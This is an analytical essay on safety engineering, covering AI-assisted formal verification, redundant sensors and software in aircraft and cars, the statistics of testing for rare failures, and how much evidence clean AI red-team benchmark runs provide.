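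Other teams soon removed some of the limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof, written by AI models with guidance from human experts, that covers a complete Linux program on x86. In November, Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went well beyond the absence of crashes and proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, as compiled for the ARM chips that most phones use. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which prevents an attacker who steals today's keys from reading yesterday's messages. The researchers did not have to modify Signal's code.

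### Kleppmann's prediction after a year

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He gave three reasons: proofs would become far cheaper, AI-written code would need them because people could not review it all, and the precision of proof checkers would make up for the unreliability of language models. He set no date beyond "the foreseeable future", and suspected that engineering culture would soon limit adoption more than technology would.

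His prediction about the price came true sooner than he seems to have expected. When he wrote, a specialist still had to guide the process, and he imagined full automation "in the next few years". Less than a year later, DeepMind's prover agents were working autonomously once a person had approved the specification.

Whether proof is now mainstream depends on whether that means widespread interest or widespread use. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says it is, citing the many new companies in the field and the leading developers of AI coding tools who now discuss it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, reports a large rise in Google searches for the subject over two years. This evidence shows interest, but not necessarily use. AI companies produced the largest proofs of 2026, and they had an additional reason to pay for them because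 the proofs advertise their models.

There is less evidence of change among ordinary programmers. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, wants verification everywhere, but says that existing tools have had no noticeable effect on how most engineers work. He thinks better AI provers will not change this unless people who build everyday applications learn to ask for proofs and reason about them. He wrote this in the summer, before the autumn's results, but those results don't resolve his concern about habits. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* also warns that organisations may not adopt verified code once it exists. It considers verifying projects of more than a million lines a high-risk bet, and recommends starting with widely used projects of under 200,000 lines.

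So the prediction has come true for the cost of proofs but not yet for everyday practice. Still, the past year is strong evidence that cost had been an obstacle, because once proofs became cheaper, people verified software that they had left unverified for decades. The lower cost may not explain all of this work, since AI also became good at finding and exploiting bugs in the same period, which gave developers more reason to want proofs.

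The A1 systems failed because buyers had to accept controls that few people wanted, and the new proofs also avoid this problem. When a proof covers the compiled code of an existing library, the library's users can keep running the same program, perhaps with a few bugs fixed.

### Deciding what to prove

Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries in weeks partly because they had to write almost no specifications. The same requirement, that the program not crash, suits every library, and the fuzz tests had already identified the functions to check. Most other requirements are particular to one program, and often nobody has written them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs in which software breaks one of these unwritten rules. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools can detect. For example, an online shop's software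 could let a customer use the same voucher twice without crashing.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that cheap proofs have moved the bottleneck to this part of the work. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into formal language. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct, because the checker only compares the model's proof with a description and a specification that the model also wrote. Their employer sells verification services and would benefit if customers believed specifications need experts.

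Keles isn't selling such a service in his essay and is enthusiastic about AI proofs, but he reaches a similar conclusion. People used to be able to infer something from the existence of a theorem simply because proving it took so much work. Nobody would have spent 20 person-years proving something trivial about a kernel, and other researchers would have noticed if they had. Now that a model can produce a proof in an afternoon, readers learn little from the label "formally verified" until they know which property was proved. Keles would like people to say instead that they have verified certain properties of a program.

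People may still have a lot to check. In the Signal project, 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip. Those 26,000 lines are about 1/250 the length of the proof, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel. If any of them is wrong, the theorem may not mean what its readers think. The chip description can be reused for every program that runs on the same chip.

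Researchers can test a specification as well as read it. In a related experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language, along with a proof that it followed a formal specification of Python. The proof's value depended on whether that specification was right, so the researchers tested it by running 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and that the other 850 or so were exceptions the researchers already knew about.

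Writing a specification can be worthwhile even before any code exists. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule designed to ensure that users of a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, could always pay their transaction fees. The developers began the formal work before they wrote the program, and within a few weeks they found a mistake in the rule itself, which would have remained even if they had proved that the code followed the rule.

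Kleppmann had expected writing specifications to become the hard part, but he still counted this as progress because a specification takes much less time to write than a proof by hand. He is probably right as far as the price of software is concerned, but most of the remaining cost is the time of people who understand what the program is for.

### A bug underneath a proof

Even a correct proof of a good specification can sit on faulty foundations. In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a program that compresses files. One of its main theorems says that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (A program that left the data untouched would satisfy this theorem too, so it can't be the only requirement.)

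*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to find bugs in a program proved correct in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code would not know it had proofs. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 105 million fuzz tests. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, an excellent result for this kind of software, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

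One bug was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archive headers. The header of a tiny file could list the size of its data as several exabytes, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs in order to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra space for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, n can be as large as 2^64 − 1. Adding 24 to that gives a number too large for 64 bits, so the result wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved only 23 bytes, then let the program read in far more data than they could hold. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

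The theorem about compression was still true. It described the program as written in Lean, on the assumption that the runtime would execute it correctly. Proofs about compiled machine code, like those for the OSS-Fuzz libraries and Signal, remove much of this risk because they cover any supporting code in the finished program. They depend instead on a correct description of the chip and the operating system. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds proofs of cryptographic software, publishes a list of everything a reader still has to trust, including the chip description, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the wording of the theorems.

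The bugs were outside the proved part, so none of this makes proof a poor method. Years earlier, researchers who tried to break the CompCert compiler likewise found faults in its unverified front end and none in the verified stages they tested. But a buyer does need to know which parts of the software have been proved.

### Why the proofs have not reached the behaviour of AI models

All these proofs are about ordinary software, which consists of instructions written by people or AI models. A large AI model is also software, but its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training. The code that multiplies those numbers is fairly short, and someone could prove it correct. That proof would show that the computer did the arithmetic properly, but not whether the answer was safe.

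A more useful theorem would need a specification of safe behaviour. If the requirement is that the model must never help anyone make a weapon, "help" has no definition that a proof checker could use. The same paragraph of chemistry might be harmless when given to a student but supply the one missing step to someone building a weapon, and the model often cannot distinguish between them. Developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these rely on readers' judgement and use words such as "reasonable" and "harmful", which people interpret differently.

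Some properties of neural networks are precise enough to prove. A typical property is that changing each pixel of a particular photograph by a tiny amount will not change the label the network gives it. The difficulty is the size of the calculation. Many networks consist of simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit creates two cases, so a network with n units can have up to 2^n combinations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Their solver could rule out most of the roughly 10^90 possible combinations in large groups. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosion in the amount of calculation in the worst case.

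Later tools can handle much larger networks, but they mostly prove the same narrow kind of property, and large language models are far larger still. AI provers may push the limit further. Ordinary software was easier for them, though, because programmers build it from parts with definite purposes, and those purposes suggest the invariants. Training does not necessarily produce such orderly parts, and a network might behave well even if no short proof of this exists.

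The most ambitious proposal is to verify the AI's actions instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) calls for three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's actions could lead to unacceptable ones. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to pursue this approach. It looks most practical for narrow jobs such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good equations and can state the safe limits for voltage and frequency. For a general assistant, the model of the world would have to include how people react to what they read. An error in that model would undermine the guarantee, as the one in the Lean runtime did, and would be much harder to find.

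Proof can already protect the ordinary software that surrounds an AI model. The kit that Cherny had Opus 5.5 examine is an example, since developers use it to build AI agents. A developer could prove that an agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works, never lets it change files outside one folder. The proof would hold however capable or badly behaved the model was, as long as the proof's description of the machine was correct. It would not cover an email that the agent had permission to send.

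## Redundant sensors, duplicate software and backup drivers

Proving software correct does not prevent hardware faults such as an iced-over sensor or a broken wire, so engineers usually fit a spare to deal with them. Most of the cost of a spare is repeated for every unit built, and the safety it adds depends on how often it fails together with the original.

### Two out of three

Suppose a sensor has a 0.001 chance of giving a wrong reading during a flight. An engineer fits three of them, and a computer uses whatever reading at least two agree on. This two-out-of-three vote goes wrong only if two or more sensors fail on the same flight. If each fails with probability p, regardless of what happens to the others, the chance of that is

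3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 0.000003

For three times the price, failure has become more than 300 times less likely.

Real sensors rarely fail independently. Three sensors of the same model can share a manufacturing fault, ice up in the same cloud, or be affected by the same mechanic's mistake. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and often assume that it accounts for 1 to 10 per cent of a component's failures. At 5 per cent, the chance that a shared cause disables all three sensors is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Independent failures add 3 × 0.00095², or about 0.000003. The total is nearly 18 times the figure for fully independent sensors, and about 95 per cent of that total comes from the shared cause.

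Adding more copies barely helps, because even fifty identical sensors would all fail together with probability 0.00005. Making the three sensors less alike helps much more. If using three different designs cut the shared fraction from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the total would fall to about 0.000013, a fourfold improvement without an extra sensor. But different designs add costs, such as those of separate suppliers, spare parts and repair manuals.

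The next table compares one, two and three sensors, again with a 5 per cent shared fraction. It assumes that a shared cause makes all the sensors give the same wrong reading, while sensors that fail independently give different wrong readings.

| Arrangement | Computer accepts a wrong reading | Computer must stop using the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.001 | – |
| Two sensors, compared | 0.00005 | 0.0019 |
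| Three sensors, with a vote | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |

When two sensors disagree, the computer can detect that one is wrong but not which, so the safe response is to ignore both. A third sensor lets the computer keep operating after a disagreement, but adds no protection against wrong readings that agree. A third sensor is therefore much more useful in a system that cannot safely switch off.

Redundant sensors can agree on a wrong reading. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, froze at similar angles. The flight computers relied on the two that agreed and pushed the nose down. The plane lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent by switching off part of the system.

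### Writing the same program several times

Three copies of one program protect against a broken computer but not against a bug, because all three will make the same mistake on the same input. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. The US Space Shuttle used a related idea, with four computers running the same flight software and a fifth holding a backup written by a different contractor.

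The idea of redundancy came from hardware, where spare parts work well because parts tend to wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design mistakes in software will not necessarily be independent too.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification, which described a simple system for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every version on a million test inputs. Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed about 700 times. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together. If the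 failures had been independent, there would have been about 130 such inputs.

Based on these counts, a vote among three versions would have failed about 37 times in a million tests, averaged over every possible trio, compared with 700 for a single version and about 1 for three truly independent versions. Voting would therefore have removed about 95 per cent of the failures, which is a large improvement but far less than the formula for independent versions predicts.

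Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, later examined the programmers' mistakes. Some programmers had made the same error. Others had made unrelated errors that showed up on the same inputs, because certain cases, such as awkward arrangements of points on a plane, were hard for everyone. Writing each version in a different programming language would not make these cases easier. Voting also does not protect against an error in the specification, because every team follows the same one.

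Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, partly because students had written the programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that some critics had misdescribed their work and claims. They had tested whether versions fail independently, a narrower question than whether several versions are useful. Professional teams might have produced fewer shared errors, but anyone who wants to rely on the formula has to show this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can show this at the extremely low failure rates that aircraft require.

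Cost was also a major issue for N-version programming and kept it mostly within safety-critical work, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), which puts the price of N versions at roughly N times the price of one. Unlike a spare sensor, a second version is mainly a fixed cost, but every later change has to be made in every version. The same money could also pay for more testing of a single program.

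AI has made the extra versions cheap to produce, and Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again, which suggests that the cost had discouraged them. Lower cost does not make the versions independent, however. Several programs from one AI model may well share more mistakes than programs from 27 people, since the same habits and misreadings recur in each attempt.

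### The unused sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used only one of them on any given flight. MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle was too high, without a command from the pilots. False readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

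Boeing saved no hardware by using one sensor for MCAS on the 737 MAX, because the plane already had a second. It would have had to design, test and certify software to compare the two, but it could have spread that fixed cost over the thousands of planes it expected to sell. It had already built a version of MCAS that used two sensors for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker.

The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It traces MCAS's reliance on a single sensor to a hazard rating. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault and stop it within four seconds, so the failure was not rated dangerous enough to require a second sensor.

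Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". Three months later Boeing allowed the system to move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Participants in a June 2016 review meeting discussed faulty readings and concluded that no redesign was needed.

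Boeing also had a strong financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, Boeing would have had to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably, which the committee estimates would have totalled nearly $400 million. According to notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting, emphasising that MCAS was new might lead to more certification work and training.

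The committee has more direct evidence about synthetic airspeed, a different safety feature that calculates a plane's speed from other instruments and can also help expose a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. An engineer complained that managers had rejected it three times because of its cost and its possible effect on training. The use of a single sensor seems to have resulted mainly from the mistaken hazard rating. The training goal was probably one reason nobody with authority reconsidered it, but this is an inference.

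Two of the executives in charge told the committee that the training goal was about safety rather than money. A pilot may fly an older 737 and a MAX on the same day, and is less likely to make a mistake if the two handle alike. That is a good reason to make the planes similar, but MCAS was a difference between them, and the goal of similarity doesn't justify hiding it from pilots or letting it depend on one sensor.

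By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, almost 50 times the possible payment to Southwest. Giving up a cheap safeguard to avoid a $400 million payment makes financial sense only if the chance of a $19 billion loss is below about 2 per cent, and this leaves out the deaths. The comparison is rough, because Southwest was only one customer and the final losses were higher.

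After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop repeatedly pushing the nose down. Two sensors are enough to make MCAS safe because pilots can fly the plane without it. European regulators also asked for a third, calculated reading so that the computers could identify which sensor was wrong. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the largest model, the MAX 10, with an enhanced angle-of-attack system on 20 October 2026, and airlines must update their existing MAX planes by October 2029, eleven years after the first crash.

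### Tesla takes sensors away

Tesla's website once advertised the company's forward-facing radar as a source of data on "a redundant wavelength" that could detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust, according to IPVM. In May 2021 Tesla began leaving radar out of Model 3 and Model Y cars built in the United States, and in 2022 it removed radar from the Model S and Model X. In October 2022 it also began to drop ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. Each car had 12 of them, mostly for parking and detecting nearby objects, according to Motor Authority.

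Tesla presents the move to cameras alone as a safety decision. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in 2021 that cameras are much more precise than radar and that a car with both has to choose which to rely on when they disagree. Car radars of the time did have trouble distinguishing a stopped vehicle from a bridge or a road sign, so a car that relied on the radar might brake unnecessarily, and one that ignored it might hit a parked fire engine.

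Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 per cent of obstacles and each raise one false alarm per 1,000 miles, independently. A car that brakes when either detects something misses only 1 obstacle in 10,000, but brakes for nothing twice as often as a car with only one of them. If the car waits for both to agree, it has almost no false alarms but misses nearly 2 per cent of obstacles. Good software can do better than either rule by relying more on radar in fog and more on cameras in clear weather. But such software takes work to write and test, and Musk's objection is reasonable if the second sensor is poor enough.

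His objection applies less well to glare, fog and dust. A Tesla has eight cameras, so it can cope with losing one, but these conditions can affect all eight at once. Removing radar eliminated a part but increased the share of failures that have a common cause.

Cost is a plausible part of the explanation, although the saving per car was small. Engineering analysts at Munro Live estimated that leaving out the ultrasonic sensors saved up to $114 per car, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla to save US$114 in ultrasonic sensors per car*. Across the 1.8 million cars Tesla delivered in 2023, this would be about $200 million. Electrek (2022) thought that Tesla truly believed in its cameras, but criticised it for removing the sensors before it could replace all their functions. New cars temporarily lost parking assistance and the feature that brings a parked car to its owner. If its reasons were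 purely about engineering, Tesla could have waited until the replacement software was ready, so the timing suggests that cost or a shortage of parts also mattered.

Adding hardware back after a car is sold costs far more than leaving it out saves. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) gives an estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 per car for replacing the computers and cameras in older Teslas. These upgrades do not include radar, but like a radar retrofit, they require mechanics to take apart a finished car.

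The evidence on safety is mixed. Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports that, according to Tesla, the camera-only Model 3 and Model Y kept or improved their active safety ratings. InsideEVs adds that safety organisations tested and approved the camera-only features. These results count against the concern that the cars would be clearly worse at ordinary emergency braking. But standard tests do not cover thick fog or dust storms, where radar should help most.

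In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years after 354 complaints of sudden, unnecessary braking. Removing radar had evidently not stopped false alarms. In October 2024 NHTSA began to investigate Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It expanded that inquiry to about 3.2 million cars in March 2026, and raised concerns that the software failed to detect when its cameras' view was poor, or to warn the driver in time. This is evidence of a weakness in the camera system, but it does not establish that radar would have prevented the crashes, because nobody has compared otherwise identical cars with and without it.

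### Waymo's smaller sensor set and the price of lidar

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Lidar works in the dark, and glare affects it much less than it affects cameras. Heavy rain or fog can degrade lidar, but radar works better in those conditions.

Waymo has removed sensors too. The fifth generation of its system, from 2020, had 40 sensors: 29 cameras, 5 lidars and 6 radars. The sixth, presented in August 2024, had 23: 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. The company said that better sensors let it cut costs without giving up safety, and that the different types still had overlapping views.

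This way of saving money makes sense because sensors of the same type can fail from the same cause. When several cameras cover the same area, removing one only slightly reduces protection against glare, since glare could have affected them all. Much more protection would be lost by removing the only radar or lidar. However, some of the 16 cameras probably covered different areas, so Waymo had to make up for them with wider or sharper views.

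The two companies also had different businesses. If a taxi driver costs $25 an hour, $10,000 in sensors costs the same as 400 hours of the driver's time, or ten working weeks. A taxi company that no longer needs the driver soon earns that money back. A private buyer who still has to watch the road saves no wages, and acts as the backup when the cameras fail. This made Tesla's choice to rely on cameras easier to defend while it sold only driver assistance. In June 2025 it started its own taxi service in Austin, with cars that still relied on cameras.

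Musk's early case against lidar was partly about money. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* describes him as a vocal critic of its high cost. The best-known lidar of the 2010s, a spinning unit with 64 lasers from the US company Velodyne, sold for about $75,000. In 2017 Waymo said it had cut the cost by more than 90 per cent by designing its own. In late 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a lidar for ordinary cars at under $200. The Velodyne and Hesai units are not equivalent, since the first scanned in every direction and the second mainly covers the area ahead, but the fall in price is still very large.

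Lidar use rose as prices fell. Hesai shipped about 80,000 lidars in 2022 and about 500,000 in 2024, mostly to Chinese carmakers. This is good evidence that cost had kept lidar out of ordinary cars, although government support and competition between carmakers also increased its use. Tesla did not adopt lidar as the price fell, and in August 2025 Musk argued that lidar and radar make cars less safe because their readings conflict with those of the cameras.

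Price no longer explains Tesla's position on lidar very well. A $200 part would still cost Tesla several hundred million dollars a year, plus the cost of installation, computing and new software. But Musk's stated objection is about engineering and would remain if lidar were free. The available evidence cannot fully settle that dispute. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but its cars also differ from Teslas in their maps, software and operating areas, so we can't tell from its record how much lidar contributes.

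### The driver who was there just in case

The first driverless taxis had a trained employee behind the wheel who watched the road and took over when the software made a mistake. This backup is a per-use cost, adding $12.50 to each ride at $25 an hour and two rides an hour. Having a driver also removes the main reason for building a driverless taxi. Every company in the business therefore planned to do without backup drivers eventually, and money was more clearly the reason than in any other case in this section.

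A human backup is also less reliable than it seems. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had been looking at her phone, and blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Some months earlier, Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one. People find it very hard to watch a machine that almost never fails. As the software improves, the backup driver gets less practice and sees less reason to pay attention.

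In 2017, Waymo began testing cars on public roads near Phoenix with no one in the driver's seat, and it opened the service to the public there in 2020. Tesla started its service in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat and began offering some rides without one in January 2026.

Redundant systems in the car and remote assistants replaced the backup driver. Spare braking, steering, power and computing systems allow the car to stop safely after a fault. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras and answers questions, such as whether the car may pass a blocked lane. At Waymo, the assistant gives advice and the car still drives itself, so a slow connection should delay the car rather than make it crash.

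Stopping safely can be difficult for a driverless car. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the collision. Someone in the driver's seat would probably have known that she was under the car.

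Remote assistants cost far less than drivers because many cars can share them. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If an assistant also cost $25 an hour, that would come to about 60 cents per car per hour.

But sharing assistants works only if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an assistant for 1 per cent of the time. On average, 30 cars will need one at any moment, and if their problems are independent, the number will almost never reach 70. If a single event causes problems for a third of the cars, 1,000 will need help at once.

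On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm this. So many lights were out that the requests piled up, and cars waited for answers in the middle of junctions until Waymo suspended the service. A driver in every car would have given each one its own backup. Waymo later gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help.

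## Why testing for rare failures is expensive

Most failures that kill people are rare. Testers can show that a failure is rare only by running enough trials, and the rarer it has to be, the more trials they need. Citywide power cuts, for example, are so unusual that a taxi company can operate for years without learning how its cars will perform in one.

### The rule of three

If a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects the others, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A machine that fails on average once in 100 trials will complete ten without a failure about 90 per cent of the time, so ten clean trials are almost no evidence of a lower failure rate. It will complete 299 without a failure only 5 per cent of the time, so a tester who sees 299 clean trials has fairly good grounds to think the true rate is below 1 in 100.

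To get a general rule, set the chance of a clean run to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above that bound, n trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the machine is safe, because that probability would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

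One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs 58 per cent more trials to make the same claim.

If each trial costs $10, it costs $30,000 to show that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 trials, and $30 million to show that it fails less than once in a million. A product that has to be ten times safer costs ten times as much to test. If testing has to start over for every new version, the developer pays this cost with each release.

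### A million years of flight software

Aircraft makers need far lower failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. One copy of such a system would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A failure-free run long enough for the rule of three would take three times as long. No realistic budget would produce the evidence before the aircraft was obsolete.

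Engineers had hoped to shorten the test by fixing each bug they found, plotting how the failure rate fell, and extrapolating. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

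Running several versions of a program doesn't help with testing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Even if they fail together a thousand times as often, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

Some systems can be tested much faster than they operate. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of operation can be tested in 16 days. But flight controls handle at least ten inputs a second, so an hour of operation takes about an hour to test.

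IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims. Where formal verification is practical, it avoids this problem because it needs no trials.

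### 275 million miles

Testing is expensive even for failures as common as road deaths. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. At that speed, paying test drivers $25 an hour would cost $1 a mile, or $275 million in wages alone.

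A large company could afford that once, but the test would show only that its cars were no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody died. The table gives the miles needed for this claim and two harder ones.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
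| The rate itself, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent better than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. They would need nearly 10,000 years to detect a 5 per cent reduction in deaths. The target also changes, since the US death rate per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

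Counting injuries makes the test about 70 times shorter than counting deaths, but it supports a claim about deaths only if cars that avoid injuries also avoid deaths. A car that never bumped anyone in town but sometimes failed to detect a stationary lorry at motorway speed could have a low injury rate despite a high death rate.

### How much a clean red-team test is worth

AI developers have the same difficulty when red-teaming finds nothing. Many use a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts that ask for harmful help, and count the harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much finding no harmful answers should change someone's mind.

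The calculation compares a model that gives harmful answers at an unacceptable rate, p, with a safer model whose rate is r·p, where r might be one half. The safer model is more likely to produce a clean run, so a clean run raises the odds that the tester has the safer one. To multiply those odds by k, the tester needs

n ≥ ln k / ln[(1 − rp)/(1 − p)] ≈ ln k / [p(1 − r)]

With p at 1 per cent, r at one half and k at 10, this gives 458 prompts. A model with a 1 per cent harm rate would get through all 458 without a harmful response about one time in 100, and a model with half that rate would do so about one time in ten. If the two rates were equally likely before the test, a clean result makes the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one.

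By those figures, even the safer model would give at least one harmful answer in nine out of ten tests, so most developers with a good model would not get the clean result that the formula needs. They would have to compare the number of harmful answers instead.

The next table shows how many clean prompts each claim takes, again with a safer model at half the unacceptable rate.

| Unacceptable rate | Rule it out at 95% | Double the odds | Raise them tenfold | Raise them a hundredfold |
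|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough to detect harms that occur at a rate of 1 in 100 but far too few for much rarer ones. A model that responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000 prompts would produce no harmful responses 59 per cent of the time when tested on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts.

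Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest practical test. Even a test of that size with no failures cannot double the odds if the rate in question is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur calls this kind of limit an evidential ceiling, the most that one result can shift belief within a given testing budget. Nobody has good figures for how often models give dangerous help with biological weapons, for example, and Kaur does not claim that any particular harm falls below the limit. But rates that low could still matter. If a service handles a billion requests a day and one in 10,000 asks for dangerous help, a rate of 1 in 72,000 means about ten harmful answers a week.

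Finding a fault takes much less testing than showing that there is none. If a model gives harmful answers either once in 100,000 prompts or half as often, a clean run of AdvBench raises the odds of the lower rate by about a quarter of one per cent, while one harmful answer nearly halves them.

The limit of 100,000 prompts is a choice, and automation may raise it. If writing, answering and grading a prompt costs one cent, 100,000 prompts cost $1,000 and ten million cost $100,000. It is harder to find ten million prompts that really differ from one another.

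### Better attackers instead of more prompts

A test needs fewer trials if it better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and against a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to provide the same evidence.

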